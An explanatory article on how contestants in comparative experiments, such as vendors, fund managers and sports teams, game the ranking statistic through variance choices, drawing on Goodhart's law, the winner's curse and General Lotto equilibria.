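# Gaming the Score in Comparative Experiments: How Contestants Distort the Statistic That Ranks Them

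## What does it mean for contestants to influence the score that ranks them?

A comparative experiment ranks several parties by a number computed from their results, and whoever runs the experiment picks the party at the top. Firms choose suppliers this way, investors choose fund managers, and forecasting tournaments choose champions. Statisticians developed the theory of such comparisons for drugs, crops and materials, which have no stake in the result. A supplier or a fund manager does, and can behave differently during the test to rank higher. If it does, its score depends on both its quality and its strategy during the test.

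*Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (Toulis, Parkes and colleagues, 2018; first appeared in 2015) describes a firm that wants to know which of two vendors has the better algorithm for running ad campaigns. The firm randomly assigns customers to the vendors, counts conversions, such as purchases, over two weeks, and promises the winner a one-year contract. Random assignment keeps either vendor from getting the easier customers, but a vendor can still run one kind of campaign during the two weeks that decide the contract and another kind during the year that follows.

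### The parts of the contest

The customers are the units of this experiment, the vendors are its contestants, and the firm is the experimenter. With m units and n contestants, each contestant receives k = m/n units. The experimenter records a numerical outcome for each unit, such as purchases or profit after advertising costs.

A contestant's treatment is what it does to its units, and each treatment has several versions. For example, a vendor may advertise by phone or through social media, aggressively or cautiously. Once the units are assigned, all contestants simultaneously choose a version, and each applies its choice to all of its units. This choice is the contestant's action, which the experimenter does not see.

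In a toy example from Toulis and colleagues, a firm compares two vendors using four students as units. Vendor 1 gets two students, who buy 0 and 4 items. Vendor 2 gets the other two, who buy 1 item each. The firm needs a score function, a rule that turns the observed outcomes into one number per contestant. The sample mean is the obvious choice, but the firm could also use the median or the Sharpe ratio, an investment measure that divides the average return above a safe rate by the standard deviation of returns.

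The firm, however, cares about an action's true performance, which Toulis and colleagues define as the expected outcome on a unit if the contestant took that action and every rival were a copy of that contestant doing the same. The definition uses copies because the winner will later run the campaign alone, so the firm wants to know what happens when nobody else is advertising. If no contestant's action affects another's units, the copies make no difference and true performance is the action's expected outcome.

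Contestant $i$'s natural action, $A_i^{*} = \arg\max_a \chi(a)$, is the action $a$ that maximises its true performance $\chi(a)$, and so the one it would take if there were no contest. Its quality is $\chi(A_i^{*})$, its true performance when it takes that action. The firm wants to find the contestant with the highest quality, but it declares the one with the highest score the winner.

In the toy case, vendor 1 wins with an average of 2 purchases against 1. That may be luck, since the whole lead comes from one student. One or both vendors may also have run a campaign they would never run under contract.

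Ordinary experimental design assumes that the second possibility does not occur. It relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which says that a treatment has no hidden versions and that the treatment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another. In a flu vaccine trial, the first part fails if strong and weak doses carry the same label, and the second fails if vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated friends. When both parts hold, each unit would show exactly one outcome under each treatment, so the experiment has a fixed quantity to estimate. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on causal inference in epidemiology, explains that when a single label covers several undistinguished versions, the same person may have several possible outcomes under "the" treatment, and the estimated effect becomes unstable.

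Hidden versions can arise even when nobody acts strategically. In another example from Toulis and colleagues, teachers each deliver a new school curriculum in their own way. A researcher may hope that teaching styles average out, but can't expect this of vendors' versions, because vendors choose them with the contest in mind. Testing on more customers helps the firm measure the vendor's chosen campaign more precisely, but the firm may later get a different one.

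### Two different maximands

The firm wants the contestant with the highest quality, but each contestant wants to maximize its own probability of winning. Toulis and colleagues treat that probability as the contestant's entire payoff because the contest is winner-take-all. An action can raise a contestant's probability of winning while lowering its true performance.

Suppose the firm ranks vendors by average profit per customer. The weaker vendor can run a campaign that earns 2 per customer on average with a variance of 20, or one that earns 1.5 with a variance of 100. The rival's only campaign earns 9 on average with a variance of 1. The weaker vendor's natural action is the first campaign, since it has the higher average. But that campaign seldom produces results close to 9, while the second does so fairly often. With one customer per vendor, switching to the second campaign more than triples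 the weaker vendor's chance of winning, because that chance depends on the gap between the vendors' averages relative to their combined spread. The weaker vendor therefore deliberately chooses the campaign with the lower average profit, which makes the firm more likely to hire the wrong vendor.

The model behind this example assumes that contestants know the distribution of outcomes that each of their actions produces, that they care only about winning, and that the weaker one can greatly increase its variance while only slightly lowering its average. Real vendors know less about their own campaigns, and one with a reputation to protect may mind losing badly. The example shows that ranking by the average can reward the worse action, but how often contestants take advantage of this is an empirical question.

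A design is incentive-compatible if the natural action gives each contestant its best chance of winning, whatever the others do. Transforming the score can sometimes achieve this. A design's power is the probability that the highest-quality contestant wins when all take their natural actions. An experimenter needs both properties. For example, choosing between two vendors by a coin toss gives neither any reason to game, but it picks the better one only half the time.

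### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is known as Goodhart's Law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, and by 1970 had found what looked like a stable statistical relation between the quantity of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held up for a narrower measure. Other developed countries had similar experiences between 1972 and 1974, and the central bank's preferred measure almost always failed worst. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls turning this observation into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that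 whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for purposes of control, the regularity will collapse. The Reserve Bank's bibliography lists his conference paper as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law".

The version most people know is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It covers so many situations that it explains little until someone says how the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

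- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a lot of noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the relation.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with other aims, breaks it.

Goodhart's own case seems closest to the causal variant. The commercial banks were competing for deposits under the new rules and had no particular wish to spoil the Bank of England's statistics. A contest among vendors is adversarial, and specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The person in charge offers a reward tied to the measure, and the reward creates the motive to distort it. The regressional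 variant also applies, since any experiment with a finite number of units selects partly on luck. The two combine when a vendor switches to a campaign with more variable results, which adds to the noise on which the firm is unwittingly selecting.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional variant does not feel like something the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Both complaints have some force for contests, because selection on noise happens without pressure from anyone, and calling a distortion "adversarial" identifies who caused it but not how they did it.

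El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour harm. Their result takes this distribution as given, but contestants may have some choice over it.

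### Gaming and the winner's curse

Even if every vendor runs its natural campaign, the winner's estimate will usually be too high. If three campaigns have the same true average, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will exceed the truth by about 0.85 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but selecting the largest introduces a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse.

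*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. The selective version is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true average, which matters to a firm budgeting for the contract year. The global version is the winner's estimate minus the true average of the treatment that is really best. The selective version minus the global version is regret, the loss from having picked the wrong treatment. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the bias grows with sampling variability and the strictness of the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

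The winner's curse can arise even when the treatments cannot act. In the basic model of Berman and colleagues, the two treatments are passive and have the same variance. The firm can still choose the treatment with the highest average, because in their simulations uncorrected averages do best at keeping regret low whenever the treatments differ at all. The curse is mainly a reason to distrust the size of the winner's figure, while gaming is a reason to distrust the choice as well, because a contestant that games changes its own average and variance and so can change who wins. Reducing the winner's figure after the choice corrects the firm's budget but does not change the vendors' incentives.

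In practice, gaming the test is easy to confuse with the overstatement in a winner's score. A vendor that raises its variance also makes the overstatement larger if it wins, and a firm whose new vendor disappoints in the first year cannot tell from that alone whether anybody gamed the test.

### Routes to a higher score

A contestant can improve its chance of the top score without improving its true performance in at least five ways.

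- It can change its risk. A weak vendor gambles, as in the example above. A strong vendor may do the reverse and hold back its best campaign, if that campaign is also its most erratic and would give the rival an opening.
- It can exploit what the statistic ignores. Suppose the firm ranks by median profit. A campaign that earns 2 from 51% of customers and loses 10 on each of the others will beat one that earns 1 from everybody, although it loses almost 4 per customer on average.
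- It can select among versions. A vendor that may run ten equally good campaigns and submit the best result gets ten draws of luck to an honest rival's one.
- It can neglect what nobody measures. Conversions over two weeks do not include returned goods, or customers so annoyed that they never come back.
- It can affect its rivals. When customers talk to each other, one vendor's campaign may prompt purchases among customers assigned to the other, and the other vendor gets the credit. Each vendor then prefers a campaign that does not spread, while the firm would like one that does.

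More data weakens only some of these tactics. Gambling on the average and picking the luckiest of several equal versions both depend on noise, so they work less well as k grows. Running a lopsided campaign that wins on the median, neglecting returned goods, and keeping a campaign from spreading all work as well with a million customers as with a hundred.

### Why mechanism design does not settle the matter

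Mechanism design is the economic theory of how to set rules for self-interested participants, and auctions are its standard example. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Each bidder's private information is a preference, which they report to the auctioneer through their bid, and the payment rule gives them a reason to report it honestly.

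Toulis and colleagues point out that vendors in their setting neither receive side payments nor report their private information, which is their own quality. The firm can't use payments to adjust a vendor's incentives, because the whole contract goes to the winner and the loser gets nothing. Mechanism designers rely on the revelation principle, a theorem that lets them concentrate on schemes in which participants simply state their private information. Here the vendors act instead, and the firm observes only how their actions affect customers. If a student makes four purchases, the firm can't tell whether a sound campaign or a reckless one produced them. Because the prize is fixed, the firm has two things to decide before the vendors move: how to assign the customers and how to turn customers' purchases into a score.

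## Why does ranking by the sample mean reward changes in risk?

The sample mean is unbiased, so a campaign whose true average profit is 2 will score 2 on average. But a vendor cares about how often its score beats its rival's, which depends on the variance of its campaign's profit as well as the average.

### The probability of winning

Suppose two contestants each take an action that produces normally distributed profits, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ for contestant 1 and mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$ for contestant 2. All outcomes are independent, and neither contestant affects the other's units.

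Averaging over k units leaves each mean unchanged and divides each variance by k. The difference between the two scores is therefore normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/k$. Contestant 1 wins when this difference is positive, which, as Toulis and colleagues show, happens with probability

$$P_1=\Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

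Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It equals one half at z = 0, about 0.84 at z = 1 and about 0.16 at z = −1. Since $\Phi(z)$ increases with z, a contestant maximises its chance of winning by maximising the fraction inside the brackets, which is the gap between the means divided by the combined spread.

The firm cares only about $\mu_1$, but contestant 1 also controls $\sigma_1$. The fraction is negative if contestant 1 is weaker and positive if it is stronger, and a larger $\sigma_1$ moves it towards zero in both cases. So the weaker contestant wants more variance and the stronger one wants less. Variance alone can never make the weaker contestant the favourite, because its chance of winning only approaches one half as its variance grows.

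*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses the same formula to advise sports teams. A basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per shot either way, but the three-pointers have twice the variance. The team should shoot threes when it expects to lose and twos when it expects to win.

Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of contests. A contestant should maximise variability if it has a low mean, a large handicap or a poor result so far, and minimise it in a strong position. In some of their contests, a contestant in a middling position does best with an intermediate level. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had pairs of subjects choose between a risky and a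 safe strategy in a laboratory experiment, and the subjects mostly acted as the theory predicts.

### How much average profit a contestant would give up

A weaker contestant gains from a gamble if the gamble increases the combined spread by a larger factor than it increases the gap. In the earlier example from Toulis and colleagues, the weaker vendor's natural campaign has mean 2 and variance 20, and its gamble has mean 1.5 and variance 100. Its rival has mean 9 and variance 1. Switching to the gamble widens the gap by 7%, from 7 to 7.5, but more than doubles the combined spread, from $\sqrt{21}\approx 4.6$ to $\sqrt{101}\approx 10.0$.

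With one customer per vendor (k = 1), the natural campaign wins with probability $\Phi(-7/\sqrt{21})\approx 0.063$ and the gamble with probability $\Phi(-7.5/\sqrt{101})\approx 0.228$. Toulis and colleagues report 0.12 and 0.364 instead. No single value of k gives both of their figures, since 0.12 would need k ≈ 0.59 and 0.364 would need k ≈ 0.22. (They added this example late, replacing the one they first published.) Their conclusion still holds, because the gamble wins more often at every k.

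The weaker vendor would have accepted a much worse gamble. With a variance of 100, a campaign that lost an average of 6.35 per customer would win as often as the natural campaign, which earns 2, and any higher average would improve the vendor's chances.

For small changes, the formula gives an exchange rate between mean and variance. Holding the fraction constant, a contestant needs its mean to change by

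$$\frac{d\mu_1}{d\sigma_1^2}=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}$$

for each unit of extra variance. At the weaker vendor's natural campaign this is −1/6, so the vendor would give up to a sixth of a unit of average profit for one more unit of variance. The rate is proportional to the gap, so the contestants who are furthest behind will sacrifice the most.

For a stronger contestant the rate is positive, so it would give up some of its mean to reduce its variance. Suppose a strong vendor's best campaign has mean 9 and variance 80, and its rival's has mean 2 and variance 20. With one customer each, the strong vendor wins 76% of the time. If it can cut its variance to 5, it wins more often than that with any mean above 5.5. It might therefore give up more than a third of its average profit during the test and still be more likely to win the contract.

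Skinner gives an example from basketball, in which a favoured team deliberately fouls its opponent, who then takes two free throws instead of trying for a two-point basket. If the opponent makes 50% of its two-point shots and 55% of its free throws, fouling raises the opponent's average from 1 to 1.1 points per possession but halves the variance of its score. If the fouling team makes 55% of its own two-point shots and has 10 possessions left, then by the formula, fouling improves its chance of winning once its lead exceeds about 6 points.

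An underdog should gamble only when the added spread makes up for the lower expected score. In another of Skinner's examples, a team makes 50% of its twos and 30% of its threes, and its opponent makes 55% of its twos. Switching to threes would double the team's expected shortfall per possession, from 0.1 to 0.2 points, but raise the combined spread by only a fifth. The team should therefore start the game shooting twos and switch to threes only when it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions left.

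All of these calculations assume that a contestant's choice of risk leaves everyone's effort unchanged. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, analyses a contest in which two players choose their risk, see the total risk, and then choose how hard to work. If the favourite has a fixed lead in ability, the underdog still improves its odds by taking more risk. But more risk can lower the underdog's odds if the favourite is the player who gains more from winning. When such a contest is very lopsided, the underdog hardly tries and the favourite can win with little effort. Extra risk gives the underdog a reason to try, so both work harder, and if the favourite's effort rises enough, the underdog becomes less likely to win. A firm that lets vendors see each other's plans and then adjust their staffing may be closer to Kräkel's model than to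 the formula above.

### More data does not change the preferred action

The number of units, k, appears in the formula only as the factor $\sqrt{k}$ in front of the fraction. This factor is the same for the natural campaign and the gamble, so k does not affect which has the larger value. In this model, a contestant who would gamble in an experiment with one customer would therefore also gamble in an experiment with a million.

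A larger experiment can make the gamble futile, though. The table gives the weaker vendor's chance of winning in the example above and in a close contest against the same rival. In the close contest, the weaker vendor's natural campaign has mean 8.5 and variance 20, and its gamble has mean 8.4 and variance 100.

| Customers per vendor | Far behind, natural | Far behind, gamble | Close contest, natural | Close contest, gamble |
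|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 22.8% | 45.7% | 47.6% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| 144 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| 2,500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

For the vendor that is far behind, the benefit of gambling falls from 16 percentage points with one customer to less than 1 point with ten. In the close contest, the benefit first grows, from 2 points with one customer to 14 points with 144, then shrinks. With very little data, luck decides a close contest whatever the vendors do, so gambling adds little. Moving from a tiny test to a moderate one can therefore strengthen the incentive to gamble.

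By the same formula, the firm must multiply k by the square of the ratio between the two fractions to stay equally confident of picking the better vendor. The gamble in the original example raises the required number of customers by a factor of 4.2, and the gamble in the close contest raises it by a factor of 3.3. Adding that many customers is practical if each one costs little and the firm knows how large the vendors' gambles might be, but the firm does not observe the vendors' actions.

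Skinner points out that underdogs want short games, which agrees with the formula: the Minnesota Timberwolves had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over seven games, but nearly an even chance of outscoring them in any given minute. A fixed deficit, such as being 10 points down, matters less in a long game because the team can make it up over many plays, but the same is not true of a difference in average points per play. Skinner's claim that a team should maximise its average and can ignore variance when very many plays remain therefore does not follow. If the team that makes 50% of its twos and 30% of its threes meets an opponent that makes 80% of its twos, the formula favours threes from the start, however long the game lasts.

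In practice, luck can take a long time to average out. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of a rule change in professional esports, collects some figures from other sports. Holzmeister and Johannesson examined 7,240 matches in seven European football leagues and attributed to luck about 60% of the variation in performance relative to expectation. They also found that, over a 38-match season, the identity of the champion is sensitive to chance with probability 0.34.

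Luck may never average out if the units are not independent. Suppose a vendor builds its campaign around one slogan that either succeeds everywhere or fails everywhere, so its customers' outcomes rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two customers is $\rho$, the variance of the vendor's average is $\sigma^2[\rho+(1-\rho)/k]$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.2, the gamble with mean 1.5 and variance 100 would still beat the rival almost 5% of the time with unlimited customers, while the natural campaign would have no chance if its customers were independent. A contestant that can choose correlated risks can therefore gain from gambling however large the experiment is.

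### Switching actions during the contest

A contestant that can adjust its actions to the score has more options than one that must apply a single action to all of its units. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the weaker player chooses offence or defence each round, while the stronger player keeps to one style. Both of the weaker player's styles lose on average, but by switching between them according to the score, the weaker player can sometimes expect to come out ahead in the match.

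A two-round match shows how this is possible. Suppose that attacking wins a round 45% of the time and otherwise loses it, while defending draws 95% of the time and otherwise loses. The weaker player attacks in the first round, then defends if ahead and attacks again if behind. This player wins the match 43% of the time, loses it 30% of the time and draws the rest. In the normal model, a weaker contestant who gambled on a fixed plan could at best get close to an even chance, but here the weaker player is more likely to win than to lose. Vendors can play this way if the firm shows them their running totals.

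### When a higher average brings more risk

So far, contestants have had to give up some average profit to change their variance in the direction they wanted. In another example from Toulis and colleagues, average and risk rise together: a campaign with mean $\mu$ has a standard deviation of $\mu^2$. Doubling the average therefore quadruples the standard deviation. Each contestant chooses only its mean, up to the highest it can achieve, and contestant 1 wins with probability

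$$P_1=\Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\mu_1^4+\mu_2^4}}\right).$$

Suppose the rival's mean is 1 and contestant 1 can achieve any mean up to 10. Raising its mean above 1 gives contestant 1 a lead, but beyond some point the spread grows faster than the lead and its chance of winning falls. Setting the derivative of the fraction to zero gives $\mu_1^3(\mu_1-2)=1$, so the best mean is about 2.11. With 25 customers per vendor, contestant 1 wins about 89% of the time at that mean, 79% at a mean of 5, and 67% at its natural action of 10. The best mean is the same for every k, and it is about 2.11 times the rival's mean for any other rival.

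The strong contestant therefore hides its quality. A vendor that could earn 3 per customer and one that could earn 10 would both run a campaign that earns 2.11, and the firm could not tell them apart. A weaker contestant whose campaigns all have positive means has no such motive here, because it wants both a high mean and high variance, and the campaign with its highest mean also has the most variance.

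This kind of gaming harms the firm's choice less than the weaker vendor's gamble does. Contestant 1 is the better vendor, and holding back makes it more likely to win. But the firm learns less about how good the winner is. If the firm will outsource the work only to a vendor that earns at least 5 per customer, it might turn away one that could have earned 10. Toulis and colleagues propose ranking by the negative reciprocal of the average to remove the reason for holding back.

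### Why purchase counts can be safe

Ranking by the mean doesn't always reward a change in risk. Suppose the firm counts purchases instead of profit, and each customer's purchases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events that occur at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean. If the vendors' purchase rates are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, then for reasonably large k Toulis and colleagues obtain

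$$P_1\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\sqrt{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/k}}\right).$$

A higher $\lambda_1$ increases both the numerator and the denominator, but the numerator always has the larger effect. The derivative of the fraction with respect to $\lambda_1$ is $\sqrt{k}\,(\lambda_1+3\lambda_2)/[2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^{3/2}]$, which is positive for any pair of rates. Each vendor therefore does best with its highest possible purchase rate, whether it is ahead or behind and whatever its rival does, so ranking by the sample mean is incentive-compatible here.

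Suppose the variance of every campaign is proportional to $\mu^p$, with the same constant for both vendors and positive means. If p is at most 2, the standard deviation grows no faster than in proportion to the mean, and raising the mean always raises the chance of winning on the sample mean. If p is greater than 2, a sufficiently strong contestant will hold back. The Poisson example has p = 1, and the example with standard deviation $\mu^2$ has p = 4.

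Similarly, Skinner notes that a basketball team can increase the variance of its score by missing shots on purpose, since a shot that succeeds half the time is less predictable than one that nearly always succeeds. But if shots are independent, lowering the success rate never improves the team's chance of winning.

These results require that a vendor's mean determines its variance, which purchase counts don't guarantee. Suppose purchases per customer follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 1 for the weaker vendor's natural campaign and 2 for its rival's. The weaker vendor could instead pursue rare bulk orders of ten items, averaging 0.09 orders per customer. This would lower its mean to 0.9 purchases but raise its variance from 1 to 9. With 25 customers per vendor, the formula gives it about a 5% chance of winning with bulk orders, compared with about 0.2% without them.

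## What happens when every contestant can choose its risk?

In the examples so far, one vendor changed its risk while its rival's campaign stayed fixed. If the rival can gamble too, each vendor's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The normal formula also describes a gamble only by its mean and variance, but real gambles can be lopsided, with many tiny results and a few huge ones. A game theory model drops both restrictions and can be solved by hand.

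### The model and its origins

Each contestant has a fixed mean m and may choose any distribution of outcomes that has this mean and never goes below zero. All contestants choose at the same time. Each contestant's outcome is an independent draw from its chosen distribution, and the highest outcome wins. This one outcome is the contestant's whole score, so the model fits an experiment with one unit per contestant, or one in which a contestant can make all its units succeed or fail together. Since every option has the same mean, gambling does not lower the average outcome, and its only harm to the experimenter is a less reliable ranking.

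Researchers studying different problems have arrived at this game. Bell and Cover (2011), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, first published in 1980, study two investors who start with equal capital and each try to finish with more money than the other. The best policy is to multiply one's capital by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and then buy the portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate. Bell and Cover's conclusion that beating a rival is compatible with maximising growth holds for the portfolio but not for the gamble, because an investor who repeated the gamble every period would typically lose about a quarter of their wealth each time.

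In Myerson (1993), *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, the contestants are politicians. Each makes voters random, non-negative offers that average 1, and the model explains why candidates might promise very unequal benefits to identical voters. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*, gave the game its usual name, General Lotto, and solved a version with whole-number outcomes. Colonel Blotto is an older game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain that a player in Colonel Blotto must always stay within budget, while a player in General Lotto must do so only on average.

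### Two equal contestants

A predictable score is easy to beat. Suppose both contestants have a mean of 10. If one always scores exactly 10, the other can win about 99% of the time by scoring 10.1 in those contests and zero in the rest.

In an equilibrium, no contestant can improve its chances by changing only its own choice. To find one, let W(x) be the probability that an outcome of x wins. Where W curves upwards, a contestant gains by replacing a middling outcome with a gamble between a lower and a higher one, and where W curves downwards, it gains by replacing a gamble with its average. So a contestant will spread its outcomes over a range only if W is a straight line there.

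An outcome of zero never wins, so the line starts at the origin. Two equal contestants each win half the time, and on a straight line the average chance of winning equals the chance at the average outcome, so W(m) = 1/2. Therefore

$$W(x)=\frac{x}{2m}\quad\text{for } 0\le x\le 2m.$$

With a single rival, W(x) is the probability that the rival's outcome is below x. The rival's outcome must therefore be uniformly distributed between 0 and 2m, and by symmetry the contestant's own outcome must be too.

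No other gamble does better against this rival. Any distribution with mean m that never exceeds 2m wins with probability m/(2m), or one half. Going above 2m wastes part of the mean, because a score of 2m already wins for certain. A safe score of exactly m also wins half the time, so contestants randomise only because a rival could exploit a predictable score.

### Larger fields

The same argument works for n equal contestants. Each wins with probability 1/n, so W(m) = 1/n and W(x) = x/(nm). To win, an outcome must now beat n − 1 rivals, so W(x) is $F(x)^{n-1}$, where F(x) is the probability that one rival's outcome is at most x. This gives

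$$F(x)=\left(\frac{x}{nm}\right)^{1/(n-1)}\quad\text{for } 0\le x\le nm.$$

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is the only equilibrium in which all contestants choose the same distribution. The table shows what the equilibrium implies when every contestant has a mean of 10.

| Contestants | Highest possible outcome | Median outcome | Share of outcomes above 10 | Average winning outcome |
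|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 7.5 | 42% | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.1 | 33% | 27.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 23% | 52.6 |

With ten contestants, most outcomes are close to zero and a few are enormous. The winner's outcome is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100 and averages more than five times the winner's mean. Half of all outcomes are below 0.2, although the contestants who produce them are exactly as good as the winner. An experimenter who treated these scores as measures of quality would see large differences where there are none.

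Fang and colleagues contrast this with earlier models that allowed only symmetric gambles, which typically predict that contestants take either as much risk as possible or none. In Gaba and co-authors' model, contestants take the maximum risk if fewer than half of them can win and no risk if more than half can, so adding a contestant changes the risk they take only if it moves the share of winners across one half. When contestants can choose lopsided gambles, each new entrant spreads everyone's outcomes further. In the table, going from two contestants to ten raises the standard deviation of each contestant's outcome from 5.8 to 20.6.

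### A weaker contestant against a stronger one

Now suppose the weaker of two contestants has a mean of 5, the stronger has a mean of 10, and both know this. The stronger contestant still chooses a uniform distribution between 0 and 20. The weaker one scores zero half the time and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution, which gives it an average of 5. It wins half of the contests in which it avoids zero, or 25% overall. If neither contestant gambled, the weaker one would lose every time.

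Neither contestant can do better. Against the stronger contestant, an outcome of x wins with probability x/20, so the weaker one, with a mean of 5, wins at most 25% of the time. Against the weaker contestant, a positive outcome of x wins with probability 1/2 + x/40, so the stronger one, with a mean of 10, wins at most 75% of the time.

A contestant with mean w has a w/(2s) chance of beating one with a higher mean s, a result that Kovenock and Roberson credit to Sahuguet and Persico. With means of 9 and 10, the weaker contestant wins 45% of the time, so the experimenter picks the stronger one only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

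In the normal model, the stronger contestant did best with as little variance as possible, but here it does better by spreading out its scores. If it always scored exactly 10, the weaker contestant could score slightly more than 10 almost half the time and win almost half the contests. Spreading out its scores cuts the weaker contestant's chance of winning to a quarter.

### Why the floor matters

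These results depend on outcomes having a lower limit. A contestant gets a chance of a high outcome by accepting more low ones, and if outcomes can't go below zero, it soon reaches the limit of that trade-off. An investment fund's outcomes stop at zero because it can't lose more than all its money, but an advertising campaign can lose money on a customer, so its outcomes can be negative.

If outcomes can go as low as −L, the same argument applies to outcomes measured from that floor, and the weaker contestant wins with probability (w + L)/(2(s + L)). With means of 5 and 10, its chance is 25% if the floor is zero, 37.5% if it is −10, and 47.5% if it is −90. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, note that when outcomes are normally distributed, with no floor and no limit on variance, the weaker of two contestants can approach an even chance of winning. Similarly,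 the weakest of n can approach a chance of 1/n, so the contest selects at random.

An experimenter that limits how much a campaign can lose therefore protects the ranking as well as its own money. The limit has to apply to the actual losses. If the experimenter merely recorded every loss as zero, a disaster would hurt the vendor's score no more than breaking even, and the vendor would have more reason to gamble.

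### How a contestant can produce the right gamble

A vendor can't directly choose a uniform distribution of results, but *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) shows how contestants could produce one by betting repeatedly and choosing when to stop. In the paper's model, each contestant's wealth moves up and down at random in continuous time. A contestant sees only its own wealth and must stop if it reaches zero. The contestant who stops with the most wealth wins.

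Suppose two contestants each start with 10 and the bets are fair. Each secretly draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, then bets until it has gained or lost that fraction of its starting wealth. A contestant that draws 0.3 stops at 7 or 13 with equal probability. Since all fractions are equally likely, its final wealth is uniform between 0 and 20, as the equilibrium requires. If a weaker contestant starts with only 5, it first bets until it has either 0 or 10, which are equally likely. If it reaches 10, it continues as the stronger contestant would.

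In the model, contestants also take bets that lose money on average, because a rival who stopped immediately would be easy to overtake. The total loss is largest when the bets are only slightly unfavourable. Seel and Strack's formula for two contestants with equal starting wealth puts the peak expected loss at about 8.6% of that wealth. If the bets are ten times as unfavourable as at this peak, the loss is less than 2%, because contestants stop much sooner. Contestants with unequal starting wealth lose a larger percentage, since the poorer one takes more risk to catch up.

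This harm depends on contestants being able to react to their own results. Seel and Strack note that if two equal contestants had to fix a stopping date in advance, and the bets lost money on average, both would stop immediately. An experimenter may therefore prevent some of the wasteful gambling by making vendors commit to a plan before the test.

### When contestants do not know their rivals' strength

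A weak contestant that knows it faces a strong one has to gamble to have any chance, but it may not know how strong its opponent is. In *Skewing the Odds*, Fang and Noe (2015) study contests in which contestants can choose any distribution with a given mean. They find that when each contestant knows only its own mean, weak contestants do not always choose high-risk strategies.

The two-contestant model shows why. Suppose each contestant is equally likely to have a mean of 5 or 10, and knows only its own. In equilibrium, the chance of winning rises linearly from 0 at an outcome of 0 to 1 at an outcome of 15, so a weak contestant wins a third of its contests and a strong one wins two thirds. Half of a weak contestant's opponents are also weak, and it beats those half the time. To win a third overall, it must beat strong opponents a sixth of the time, compared with a quarter when both contestants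 know the gap.

Weak contestants stop trying to beat strong ones when the higher mean is at least three times the lower one. Suppose the two possible means are 5 and 20. Weak contestants then choose a uniform distribution between 0 and 10, and strong ones choose a uniform distribution between 10 and 30, so the strong contestant always wins when the two kinds meet. If each knew the other's mean, the weak one would win 12.5% of the time. A firm may therefore choose better if it doesn't tell vendors whom they are competing against.

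### When only some gambles are available

Most contestants have only a few options. Hvide and Kristiansen give each contestant two, a safe one and a risky one. A strong contestant always beats a weak one if both play safe. The risky option produces either the best possible result, which beats any safe one, or the worst. In one of their examples, the risky option succeeds 25% of the time for strong contestants and 20% for weak ones. Half the potential contestants are strong, and no contestant knows how strong its rivals are.

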